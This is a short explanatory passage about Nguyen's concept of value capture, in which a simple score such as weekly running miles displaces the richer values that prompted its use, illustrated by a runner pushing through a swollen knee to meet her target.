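Nguyen worries more about scores outside games, where there is often no set end. He calls it value capture when people let a simple measure replace the richer values that led them to use it. For example, a runner might buy a watch that counts her weekly miles because she thinks a target will make keeping fit more fun. A year later, she is two miles short of that week's target and runs them even though her knee is swollen.
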